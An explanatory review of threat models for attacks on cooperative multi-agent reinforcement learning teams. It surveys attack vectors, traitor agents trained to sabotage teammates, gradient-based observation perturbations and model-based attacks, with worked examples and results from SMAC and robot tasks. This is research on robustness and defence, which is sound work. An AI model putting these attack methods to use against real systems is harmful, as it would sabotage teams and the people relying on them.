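# Threat models for a compromised agent in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

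## What is a threat model for a team of cooperating learned agents?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error to maximise one reward that the whole team shares. Each agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick, usually a neural network, is called its policy. Researchers most often have in mind applications such as robot swarms and groups of autonomous cars. Because the agents depend on one another, an attacker who compromises one of them may be able to spoil the whole team's work.

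A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker: what it controls, what it knows, when it acts, how much it can change and what it wants. The damage an attacker can do depends on these assumptions. In the simplest case, the attacker acts through one team member, the compromised agent, while its teammates receive unaltered inputs and keep following their learned policies.

### One step of a team

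Suppose three agents push a box across a floor. At each step, every agent can push forward, push backward or idle. The team earns 10 if all three push forward, 6 if one idles while the others push forward, and 0 if one pushes backward.

At each step, the world is in some state s, which covers the positions of the box, the agents and any obstacles. No agent sees all of s. Agent i receives a local observation oᵢ, perhaps only the floor in front of it, and adds this to its history hᵢ, the record of what it has seen and done so far. Its policy πᵢ maps the history to an action aᵢ, and all the agents act at once. The environment then gives the team one shared reward r, so an agent that idles while the others push gets the same reward of 6 as they do. The world moves to a next state s′, and the next step begins with new observations.

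Over a 20-step episode, the undisturbed team earns 200. If one agent breaks down and idles throughout, the team still earns 120. If an attacker makes that agent push backward throughout, the team earns nothing. Losing an agent is a different kind of harm from having it work against the team, so a damage figure can be hard to interpret without comparing it with the 120 earned when the agent idles.

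The standard formal description of this loop is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, where

- I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the set of actions open to agent i;
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the joint action a, made up of one action from each agent, takes the world from s to s′;
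- R(s, a) is the reward for joint action a in state s;
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each joint observation after a given joint action and resulting state;
- H is the number of steps in an episode, and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward function R has no index i because all agents share it, which makes the problem cooperative. The team seeks a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ.

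Finding the best such set is extremely hard. Amato notes that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, so solving it exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practitioners settle for the policies a learning algorithm finds. Those policies are trained mostly in situations that reasonably cooperative teammates bring about, which rarely include a teammate pushing backward step after step.

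Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to the histories and actions of all agents and often to the true state as well. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Many teams also use parameter sharing, where all agents use the same network, so an attacker who copies one agent's network has the network of every agent.

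Two methods of this type appear often in the literature on attacks. One is *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), which gives each agent a network that scores its own actions. It trains these networks together through a mixing network, which combines the scores into one estimate of the team's return, Q_tot. The mixing network satisfies ∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0, where Qₐ is agent a's score, so raising one agent's score never lowers Q_tot. As a result, when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the agents together pick the joint action that Q_tot ranks highest.

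MAPPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common single-agent algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. During training, a separate value network uses global information to estimate the expected outcome, but the agents don't use this network once they are deployed. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO at length in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*.

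### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can interfere with any exchange between an agent and its environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks on a single agent by whether the attacker manipulates the state, the observation, the action or the reward. The same categories apply to an agent in a team.

| Place | Undisturbed | Under attack | In the box-pushing team |
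|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | agent i receives oᵢ | agent i receives oᵢ + δ | Agent 3 perceives the box as already at its goal, and its own policy picks "idle" |
| Action | the environment receives aᵢ | the environment receives a′ᵢ | Agent 3 picks "forward" and the attacker sends "backward" |
| Reward | the learning algorithm receives r | the learning algorithm receives r′ | During training the attacker reports 10 whenever agent 3 idles |
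| State or transition | the world is in s and changes by T | the world is in s + δ, or changes by T′ | The attacker drags an obstacle into the path of the box |

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, give physical examples for a self-driving car. An attacker can blind its cameras with lasers (observation), rearrange obstacles on the road (state), or, if the reward depends on the distance to a destination, spoof the GPS signal (reward). They also identify the experience memory, a store of past steps that many algorithms learn from, as a target. An attacker who can edit this memory can falsify observations, actions and rewards after they are recorded.

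An observation attack changes what one agent observes but leaves the environment as it was, while a state attack changes the environment itself for every agent. The two are easy to confuse because both add a perturbation δ. A reward attack affects the team's behavior only while an agent is learning, because a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change, does not use the reward.

### Knowledge, timing, budget and objective

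*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) characterises an attacker by its goal, knowledge and capabilities. For tasks with many steps, a threat model should also list the attacker's timing and budget separately.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the policies' parameters, to black-box, where it lacks them. Demontis and colleagues, however, use "black-box" only for an attacker that knows nothing about the system.

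The timing of an attack includes both the stage at which it happens and the time steps it targets. An attacker can corrupt training, which is called poisoning, or leave training alone and attack the finished team. An attack on a finished team has two phases, preparation and deployment, and the attacker may have far better access during preparation. The attacker can also choose which time steps to attack. Behzadan and Munir describe an attack on agents trained to play Atari games that altered only a quarter of the observations, at moments when the choice of action mattered most, and did as much harm as altering all of them.

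The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For observations, the usual limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no feature of the observation may change by more than ε. The budget may also limit how many features, steps or agents the attacker can alter. An ε limit suits continuous quantities such as a steering angle, but makes little sense for the box-pushing agents' actions, since "backward" is not a slightly perturbed "forward". For such a team, the budget has to limit the number of steps at which the attacker replaces an action.

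An attacker's objective may be to minimise the team's reward, force a specific action, or steer the world into a specific state. The objective affects how the attacker computes its attack. McMahan and colleagues show that designing the best attack against a single agent is itself a Markov decision process, the standard model for single-agent reinforcement learning. The attacker can therefore use the same tools as the defender and train its attack by trial and error. Something similar holds for a team with frozen policies, because the teammates are then part of the attacker's environment, although the attacker may see them only in part.

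### Five attack vectors

The most developed classification for multi-agent systems comes from Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 57 papers whose journal version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. Its subject is attacks at execution time, after training, which is why reward attacks are absent. It distinguishes five attack vectors, or means of carrying out an attack:

- **Action perturbation.** The attacker overwrites the action that an agent chose. The survey found five papers on this, all of which modelled a single agent.
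- **Observation perturbation.** The attacker alters the observation that an agent receives, by tampering with its sensors or with the environment in front of them.
- **Communication perturbation.** The attacker intercepts messages between agents and changes them.
- **Malicious communications.** The attacker composes messages of its own and sends them to the agents, which spares it the interception.
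- **Natural adversarial examples.** The attacker takes ordinary, permitted actions in the environment and so brings about states that the target's policy handles badly.

Standen and colleagues consider the last of these the most feasible, because the attacker only needs to be able to act, but also the most difficult to carry out and the least effective. This ranking is their judgement, and they call for research to measure the impact of the different vectors.

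Of these channels, the four-place table leaves out only messages, which researchers have since studied more closely. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate harmful messages and found that many leading methods for communicating teams were vulnerable to it. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) developed ways to choose which agent to attack, which message to alter and when. Their methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios they tested.

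The vectors overlap, as the survey acknowledges for messages, which can be part of an observation or count as actions. A compromised agent creates another overlap, because the label that fits depends on whose failure one is studying. If an attacker makes agent 3 push the box backward, this is an action perturbation for agent 3. For agents 1 and 2, it looks much more like a natural adversarial example, because nobody has touched their inputs and a permitted action produced the strange situation they face.

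### Why a Dec-POMDP has no room for an adversary

Standen and colleagues also argue that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent any of the five vectors. All its agents receive the same reward R, so the model cannot give one agent a goal hostile to the team.

A partially observable stochastic game can include an enemy because it has the same ingredients as a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Amato describes the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which all the Rᵢ are equal. In the box-pushing team, agent 3 becomes an enemy if we change its reward to −R and leave agents 1 and 2 with R. Agent 3 then gets −10 when all push forward and 0 when it pushes backward, so it prefers to push backward.

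A stochastic game on its own can model hostile agents that make permitted moves, which covers malicious communications and natural adversarial examples, but not an outsider who alters an observation on its way from the environment to the agent. To model that attack, Standen and colleagues extend the game with a function vᵢ that replaces oᵢ with an altered o′ᵢ, along with parameters for the attack's tempo (the states at which it occurs), magnitude (how much one element may change) and scope (which elements it changes). A similar model does the same for actions.

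If the teammates' policies are fixed, one can describe the team as a Dec-POMDP and the attacker separately as a learner with its own reward, then run the experiment without a game model. A game model becomes necessary when both sides adapt, because each side's best strategy then depends on the other's. Xue and colleagues therefore treat their message attack and its defence as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

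### A confusing word, and three benchmarks

These papers use the word "victim" in different ways. For McMahan and colleagues, the victim is the agent whose interaction with the environment the attacker manipulates. In *Know Your Enemy*, a study of competitive games, it is an agent that has not been tampered with but faces an adversarial opponent. Applied to a team, the first usage makes the compromised agent the victim, while the second makes its teammates the victims. A sentence such as "the attacker observes the victim" can therefore describe two different kinds of access.

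Most experiments on teams use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit and the team tries to destroy an enemy force run by the game. In Level-Based Foraging, agents move about a grid and collect food items. Each agent and item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined levels are at least as high as the item's. In the robot warehouse tasks, agents carry requested shelves to a delivery point and put them back, earning a reward only on delivery.

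Performance without an attack varies widely on these benchmarks. Yu and colleagues report median win rates for MAPPO between 84% and 100% on all 23 SMAC maps they tried. QMIX did about as well on most of them, but on the map where six allied units face eight enemies, it won 9.4% of its games, compared with 88.3% for MAPPO. An attack on that QMIX team could therefore lower its win rate by at most 9.4 percentage points.

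## What can an attacker do by choosing one agent's actions?

An attacker with action control replaces the compromised agent's chosen action aᵢ with an action a′ᵢ of its own. The next state and the shared reward depend on the actions that reach the environment, so changing one agent's action can lower the whole team's reward.

### Degrees of control

Under permanent takeover, the attacker chooses every action of one agent for a whole episode. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes this kind of attack. The attacker chooses an agent when the episode begins and cannot switch to another.

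A weaker attacker overrides the agent's action only with probability p at each step, and otherwise the agent's own action goes through. *Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early model of this kind, preparing a single learner for the risk of temporarily losing control to a fault or a malicious attack.

The attacker may also choose a few steps at which to take over an agent. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, built such an attacker to train more robust teams. Their "Switcher" decides at each step whether to take over an agent, and which one. Each takeover carries a penalty c, so the Switcher intervenes only where the expected harm exceeds c. In Traffic Junction, a grid world where agents must cross intersections without colliding, it concentrated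 its takeovers at the intersections and at the points where agents enter and leave.

When actions are continuous, an attacker may be limited to adding bounded noise, a′ᵢ = aᵢ + δ with |δ| ≤ ε. An attacker who can shift a car's steering by at most one degree cannot swerve it into a wall, but shifting it in the same direction at every step may still take the car out of its lane if its policy fails to correct for the shift.

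The box-pushing team has no continuous actions, but it can illustrate the other degrees. Agents 1 and 2 push forward throughout, and the attacker has some control over agent 3:

| What agent 3 does | Expected team reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| "forward" throughout (no attack) | 200 |
| "backward" with probability 0.1 at each step, otherwise "forward" | 180 |
| "backward" on 3 steps, otherwise "forward" | 170 |
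| "idle" throughout | 120 |
| a uniformly random action at each step | about 107 |
| "backward" throughout | 0 |

With the random agent, the team's average reward is about 5.3 per step, the mean of 10, 6 and 0. An attacker who forces "backward" with probability 0.4 reduces the average reward to 6 per step, the same damage as a breakdown.

Every step matters equally in this example, which is rarely true of real tasks. A brief takeover can do lasting harm, for instance if it gets a unit killed early in a battle. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the damage of an attack that lasts K steps, after which the agents return to their trained policies. Its attacker alters observations, but the argument depends only on the actions that result. It compares the long-run cost of each attacked step, including any lasting harm, with the long-run cost of following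 the trained policies from that point. If the difference is never more than b, the whole attack adds at most

b(1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹) = b(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this comes to about 9.6b for ten steps and 100b for an attack that never ends.

### Why the worst behavior is a single-agent problem

Finding the most harmful behavior for one member of a team sounds like a problem in game theory. With frozen teammates it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose again that the attacker controls agent 3:

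1. Agents 1 and 2 no longer make choices that the attacker has to anticipate. Given its history h₁, agent 1 takes action a₁ with a fixed probability π₁(a₁ | h₁), and the same goes for agent 2.
2. The attacker can therefore average over their actions. If it picks a₃ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability Σ π₁(a₁ | h₁) π₂(a₂ | h₂) T(s, (a₁, a₂, a₃), s′), where the sum runs over all pairs a₁, a₂. The teammates have become part of the environment.
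3. The same average over R(s, (a₁, a₂, a₃)) gives the team's expected reward. The attacker wants this to be low, so it takes the negative as its own reward.
4. What remains is one decision-maker with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. This is a Markov decision process if the attacker sees the state and the teammates' histories, and a partially observable one if it sees only what agent 3 sees.

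In the box-pushing team, the attacker soon learns by trial and error to choose "backward". *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) sets up its attack this way, and Li and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a most harmful attacker exists against any team with fixed policies.

The attacker needs no gradients or parameters, but it must play many episodes with the frozen teammates and know the team's reward or something close to it. The reduction still works when the number of takeovers is limited, and Mguni and colleagues handle such a limit by adding the number of remaining takeovers to the state. The reduction fails if the teammates keep learning, because the attacker's environment then changes in response to the attack.

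What the attacker knows when it acts also matters. In Li and colleagues' model, the attacker and its teammates act simultaneously. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, compare such a "blind" attacker with an insider, who sees the team's planned joint action before overwriting part of it. Suppose the team's central planner, which their model assumes, sends two robots through the left or the right door, and the team earns 1 if both take the same door. If the planner always chooses left, either attacker can send its robot right, and the team earns 0. If the planner tosses a coin, a blind attacker guesses wrong half the time and the team earns 0.5 on average, but an insider can still hold it to 0. Sun and Wang prove that, in general, the team may need to randomise against a blind attacker but loses nothing by planning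 deterministically against an insider.

### An attack computed from the team's own values

Action control in cooperative teams has a history that predates most of the trained attacks. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, considered an attacker that does no training at all. It knows the team's value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the long-run reward that follows from joint action a in state s. In each state it goes through every agent j and every action aⱼ, assumes that the other agents do the best they can, and picks the combination with the lowest value:

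min over j and aⱼ of [ max over the others' actions of Q(s, a) ].

An attack occurs with probability δ at each step. The attacker can switch to whichever agent would do the most damage at that step, so in this respect the attack is stronger than taking over one fixed agent. But the attacker assumes that good play will resume at the next step, so it never sets up harm over several steps as a trained attacker might.

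Nisioti and colleagues tested this on a toy network of two computers that share work. Each can hold three tasks, receives a new one with probability 0.5 per step, and can execute a task or pass it to the other, with a small penalty either way. A computer receives a reward of 8 for each step without an overflow and a penalty of 100 for an overflow. A team trained by standard Q-learning, which learns such values by trial and error, let tasks pile up close to capacity. This was efficient without interference, but an attacker could make one computer pass its tasks on and overflow the other. The team's reward fell sharply once δ exceeded 0.1.

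Their algorithm, RoM-Q, assumes an attack of this kind whenever it updates its values during training. It learned to execute tasks early and stay away from the limit. RoM-Q earned slightly less than Q-learning when there was no attack, but more than both Q-learning and an older robust method under every attack tested. At every learning step, it has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each possible set of compromised agents. This is easy for two computers, but the computation grows quickly with team size.

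### Three sources of loss

When an attacker takes over an agent, the team loses that agent's contribution. The agent may also obstruct the others. And it may cause teammates to respond wrongly, because their policies have learned to react to what it does.

In the box-pushing team, losing agent 3's contribution lowers the reward by 4 per step (from 10 to 6), and obstruction lowers it by another 6. Wrong responses don't lower it, because agents 1 and 2 push forward whatever happens. But if they had learned to stop whenever agent 3 stops, because during training it stopped only at obstacles, an idle agent 3 would halt the whole team and reduce the reward to 0. The drop in reward from idling would then reflect more than the lost contribution. Measuring that contribution alone would require a team trained without agent 3 from the start.

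*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) comes close to comparing a hostile agent with a missing one. SMAC has a map on which ten marines face eleven, and trained teams of ten win almost every game, so the team can do without an eleventh marine. Guo and colleagues trained teams of eleven against eleven and then took over one member as a "traitor". The traitor saw only its own observations and learned from a reward that rose when its allies took damage and fell when the enemy did. Before the attack, the QMIX and MAPPO teams won all of their 32 test games. With the traitor, QMIX won two and MAPPO won none.

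Being one marine short can hardly explain this result. The traitor mostly hid behind its team while the others fought, then came forward and died after they were dead. Guo and colleagues conclude that its behavior affected its teammates' decisions. I would be more confident in that conclusion if they had also reported games without the eleventh marine.

 Marines that had trained as eleven may fight badly as ten, whatever the eleventh does.

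Li and colleagues reduce the effect of losing the compromised agent's own contribution by using a SMAC map that pits four marines against three, so the team still has equal numbers without it. In one of their games, the compromised marine walked away from the battle and two teammates followed it, which left the last one alone against three enemies. In another, it advanced, and two damaged marines fell back as if an ally were coming to relieve them. This exposed a weaker teammate, which died at once. Another attack, Adversarial Minority Influence, trains the compromised agent specifically to steer its teammates in such ways.

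Random behavior can be almost as harmful as a trained attack. On a map with five units on each side, Lin and colleagues found that random actions by one agent cut the win rate from 99.8% to 3.4%, so a worst-case attacker could do little more damage. Small teams have few spare members, and Mguni and colleagues observe that one failure disrupts their coordination disproportionately.

### Adding a hostile agent instead

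An attacker may find it easier to add a new agent than to seize an existing one. If a fourth agent joins the box-pushing team and idles, the original three still earn 10, but if a captured agent 3 idles, the team loses 4. Adding an agent removes no contribution, so all the damage must come from obstruction and wrong responses.

In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this case on SMAC. They trained teams of six and eight marines against equal numbers until the teams won nearly every game, then froze their policies and added one, two or three traitors to the team's side. The traitors cannot attack their teammates. They can only move around and collide with them, which breaks up the team's formation.

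The traitors' basic reward is the negative of the team's, as in the reduction above. Chen and colleagues found that traitors learn slowly from this signal, because their movements affect the team's reward only indirectly. They therefore added a curiosity bonus for bringing the original marines into unfamiliar positions. To measure unfamiliarity, they used two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns the marines' coordinates into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. Its prediction error Φ(s) is large for positions it has rarely met. With r as the team's reward, a traitor receives

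−r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀) over an episode because all the other terms cancel, and −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore helps the traitors explore without changing which policy is best for them.

Chen and colleagues compared traitors trained with CuDA2 with traitors that stood still, moved at random or learned from −r alone, running each experiment five times. With one traitor among six marines, CuDA2 lowered the win rate most, whether the team was trained with QMIX, MAPPO or VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX. Its advantage over −r alone was clearer with two or three traitors, who also hurt the team of six more than the team of eight. The paper plots win rates as curves and gives no table of final values. Traitors that learned from −r alone tended to run away. Those trained with CuDA2 collided with the marines at the start, then moved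 back and forth at the edge of the marines' view.

Since the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, CuDA2's advantage suggests that training on −r alone had not found the most harmful behavior available. The damage measured with any trained attacker is only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Is control of actions realistic?

Chen and colleagues turned to added agents because they consider complete access to a team's members very hard to gain in practice. If they are right, few teams will face the kind of attacker assumed in experiments with full action control.

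Such experiments would still be useful as an upper bound. Nisioti and colleagues point out that altering an agent's observations is at most as effective as controlling its actions directly. A false observation does harm only through the action the agent then takes, and an attacker who controls the agent's actions could choose that action directly. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, direct control lowered the team's reward by 10.65, only slightly more than the 10.62 from altered observations.

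The bound can fail when attacks are short. Many policies have memory, so a false observation can keep distorting an agent's actions after the attack stops. Ten steps of false observations could therefore do more harm than ten steps of takeover.

Some attackers, such as an insider or someone who has hijacked one machine, can control an agent's actions. Lin and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to gain access to one node of a distributed system but not all of them. Sun and Wang stress that a compromised agent can keep acting and appear to work normally. Defences that filter out corrupted messages do not help, because the harm comes from the action itself. Sun and Wang also prove that if the team sees only its planned actions, the states and the rewards, no learning algorithm can certify the team's worst-case performance, even after a good record, because the attacker may have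 been holding back.

A real insider may not want the lowest possible team reward. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models attackers whose objective the team does not know. For example, someone who hijacks a warehouse robot to steal one parcel would barely reduce the team's reward, and an attacker trained on the negated reward would never show that behavior.

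## What can an attacker do by altering what one agent observes?

An attacker who cannot command an agent may still be able to mislead it by changing its observation from oᵢ to oᵢ + δ. In the box-pushing team, a false reading might show agent 3 an obstacle ahead that isn't there, causing its own policy to pick "backward".

Standen and colleagues' survey describes attacks that make large changes to a small patch of an image, and others that rotate the image or change its colours. Experiments on teams usually leave out how the attacker gains access and add the perturbation δ directly to the numbers that the policy receives, usually changing each by at most ε.

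### How small a change can flip an action

Suppose agent 3 receives four numbers and has a linear policy, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to score each action, and picks the action with the highest score. The choice between "forward" and "backward" depends only on the differences between their weights. Let these differences be 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and let the observation be (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6). "Forward" then leads by

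2(0.5) − 1(0.3) + 0.5(0.4) − 0.5(0.6) = 0.6.

To shrink this lead, the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight difference and raises every number with a negative one. If each changes by ε, the lead falls by ε(2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4ε. The action flips once 4ε exceeds 0.6, which requires ε > 0.15. With ε = 0.16, the observation becomes (0.34, 0.46, 0.24, 0.76), and "backward" leads by 0.04.

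If the limit applies instead to the sum of all changes (the L1 norm), the attacker should change only the first number, which has the largest weight difference. Changing it by just over 0.3 is enough, whereas the attack that shifts all four numbers needs a total change of just over 0.6. But that attack moves the first number only half as far.

The calculation follows *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which showed that an attacker who can change each of n inputs by up to ε can shift a linear score by up to εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. A policy with more inputs is therefore easier to fool. In the example, m is 1, so with 96 inputs instead of four, an ε of about 0.006 would erase the lead of 0.6.

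Near any given observation, a neural network is approximately linear, with its gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Iterative methods take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim the result to fit the budget. Computing the gradient requires the policy's parameters, but the black-box attacks in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) don't need them.

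Agent 3 can also idle. Suppose "forward" leads "idle" by only 0.2, and the absolute weight differences between these two actions add up to 2. An ε above 0.1 then lets an attacker put "idle" ahead of "forward". The attacker may still be unable to force the most harmful action. With ε = 0.12, the attacker can stop agent 3 from pushing, which lowers the team's reward from 10 to 6, but cannot make it push backward, which would lower the reward to 0.

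### The first attack on a cooperative team

Lin and colleagues were the first to study attacks of this kind on a cooperative team. They trained a QMIX team on the SMAC map 2s3z, where two Stalker units and three Zealot units face an identical enemy force. The attacker could alter one Stalker's observations, each made up of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

Making the Stalker change its action is not enough, because the new action may be just as good. The attacker also can't rely on QMIX's mixing network to identify the most harmful action. That network learned to estimate the team's return while every agent chose its best action, so its estimates are poor when one agent misbehaves. Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two steps:

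1. Train an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning, with the other four agents' policies frozen, to pick the actions that most reduce the team's reward.
2. At each time step, craft a false observation that makes the Stalker's own policy pick the action that the adversarial policy recommends.

To test the first step separately, they gave several policies direct control of the Stalker for 500 games each:

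| How the Stalker's actions were chosen | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy (no attack) | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest score from the Stalker's own network ("locally worst") | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Adversarial policy, regularised | 9.35 | 0% |

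The reward stays well above zero even when the team always loses because SMAC also rewards damage to the enemy.

The second step was harder. After a single FGSM step, the team still won 28.7% of its games, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. One difficulty was that changing one input often moved the scores of all actions in the same direction. If the Stalker's health reading rises, for example, the scores of all actions may rise. Lin and colleagues therefore changed inputs in pairs, choosing those that raised the score of the target action and lowered the scores of the others. If small changes failed, the attack tried larger ones.

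They also regularised the adversarial policy by adding a penalty λd² to its training loss. Here d is the gap between the Stalker's score for its preferred action and its score for the target action, and λ sets the penalty's weight. This was meant to steer the policy towards actions that a false observation could induce.

The complete attack lowered the team's reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate to 0%, nearly matching direct control. Without the regularisation penalty, the reward fell by 10.54 instead of 10.62, so the penalty made little difference. The paper gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9% in its abstract and 99.8% in its results, but this discrepancy hardly matters because the win rate under attack was 0%.

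The results were very different when the attack could change inputs only in small fixed steps of 0.1. Aiming for the locally worst action still cut the win rate to 2%, but aiming for the adversarial policy's choices left it at 83%, or 81% with regularisation. The policies that did the most harm under direct control were therefore almost useless to an attacker with little room to alter the observation. The gap d also seems to be a poor measure of how hard an action is to induce, since the locally worst action has the largest gap by definition but was the better target here.

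Lin and colleagues describe the changes to the observation as minor. On average, the changes added up to 8.33 across the 96 inputs. That would be less than 0.09 per input if spread evenly, but an attack that changes inputs in pairs can concentrate the changes in a few inputs. Moving eight inputs by about 1 each, half of their range, would give nearly the same total. Some of the inputs are discrete, so the attack may give them values that the game could never produce. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on the continuous inputs alone and saw no major difference.

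*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) deals with unreachable actions more thoroughly, although it studies single agents. In its attack, a learned "director" proposes how to shift the agent's action probabilities, and an "actor" crafts the observation that shifts them as far as possible in that direction. The director learns from what the agent then does, so it gains nothing by proposing shifts that the actor cannot produce. Attacks on teams still often choose the actions first, as the MinMax attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does.

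### Predicting harm with a model of the environment

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, dispensed with the adversarial policy. Their attack, c-MBA, uses a neural network f that predicts the next state from the current state and the team's actions. The attacker trains f in advance on recorded steps and chooses a failure state s_fail, such as a walking robot lying on the ground. At each step of the attack, c-MBA looks for the δ that minimises

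d(f(s, a), s_fail), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where d is a distance and a is the joint action that results when the compromised agent receives oᵢ + δ. The search starts from a random δ, works out the agent's action, predicts the next state and measures how far it is from failure. It then uses the gradient to adjust δ and repeats the calculation. Because c-MBA adjusts the observation directly, it never has to aim for an action that the policy will not take.

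The attacker can define the failure state by hand or use the state that followed the lowest-reward step in the recorded data. Pham and colleagues found that the second method worked at least as well as the first.

They tested c-MBA on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. In one task, four agents each control one leg of an "ant". The agents had learned with MADDPG, an algorithm suited to continuous actions. When the attacker altered one agent's observations with ε = 0.05, c-MBA reduced the ant's reward by 66% more on average than a version of Lin and colleagues' attack adapted to continuous actions. It reduced the reward about six times as much as Gaussian noise did and nine times as much as uniform noise.

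These agents are parts of one body, so a single leg moving wrongly can make the whole team fail. In one recorded episode, the ant flipped over. Separate robots don't depend on one another in this way. In a task with separately moving particles, Pham and colleagues' c-MBA attack did only slightly better than random noise against two agents, but clearly better against three.

c-MBA also looks only one step ahead. Sun and colleagues give an example in which such a short-sighted attacker keeps an agent from its best action at every step but never leads it into a trap several steps away. An adversarial policy trained on long-run reward can plan for the trap. Its weaker showing on the ant may mean that a million steps of training were not enough, or that the false observations failed to induce the actions it chose. Pham and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

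Pham and colleagues argue that training an adversarial policy is impractical because it takes many samples and may require control of the whole team, but preparing c-MBA has similar requirements. They recorded a million steps for each task, some with the agents acting at random, which an attacker could arrange only with control of the team or a simulator. The model can be crude, however. In the ant task, a network that made one pass through 200,000 recorded steps supported an attack about as strong as the attack from a network trained for up to 100 passes through a million, although the first network's prediction error was more than twice as large (0.79 compared with 0.33).

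An attacker can do more damage by choosing which agents to mislead. Pham and colleagues trained a second network to make this choice at each step. On a running robot with six agents, one per joint, the loss of reward was 33% greater than when attacking fixed agents and 80% greater than when picking agents at random. Switching at random usually did less damage than staying with the best fixed choice. The trained method requires access to every agent's state, even if the attacker alters only a few observations.

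### Why control of actions is at least as harmful

An attacker who controls an agent's actions can do at least as much damage as one who alters its observations, because a false observation does harm only through the action it causes. This assumes that both attackers target the same agent, act at the same steps and have the same knowledge. The attacker who controls actions can then run a copy of the agent's policy on any false observation õ and take the resulting action. Each action a has the same probability π(a | õ) under both attacks, so the expected reward is also the same.

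Sun and colleagues express the same idea in terms of policies. An observation attack in effect replaces the agent's policy, and a budget of ε restricts the attacker to a set of replacements. An attacker who fully controls the agent's actions can use any replacement. With ε = 0.12, a policy that makes agent 3 push backward was outside the restricted set.

The argument needs all three conditions. Without a copy of the policy, an attacker who controls actions may not be able to reproduce the effect of a false observation. If the policy has memory, that attacker must also keep controlling the agent's actions for as long as the false observation would have influenced them. And an attacker that switches between agents, as c-MBA can, may do more damage than one that controls a single agent throughout. The ordering also applies only to the best possible attacks, so a poorly trained action attack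 may well do less harm than a good observation attack.

A limit on actions can also reverse the order. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack on one agent with a budget of 0.2. The budget limited the size of the change to observations, but for actions it meant that the agent followed a hostile policy with a weight of 0.2 and its own policy with a weight of 0.8. Because the two budgets measure different things, we can't infer from the ordering which attack should do more damage.

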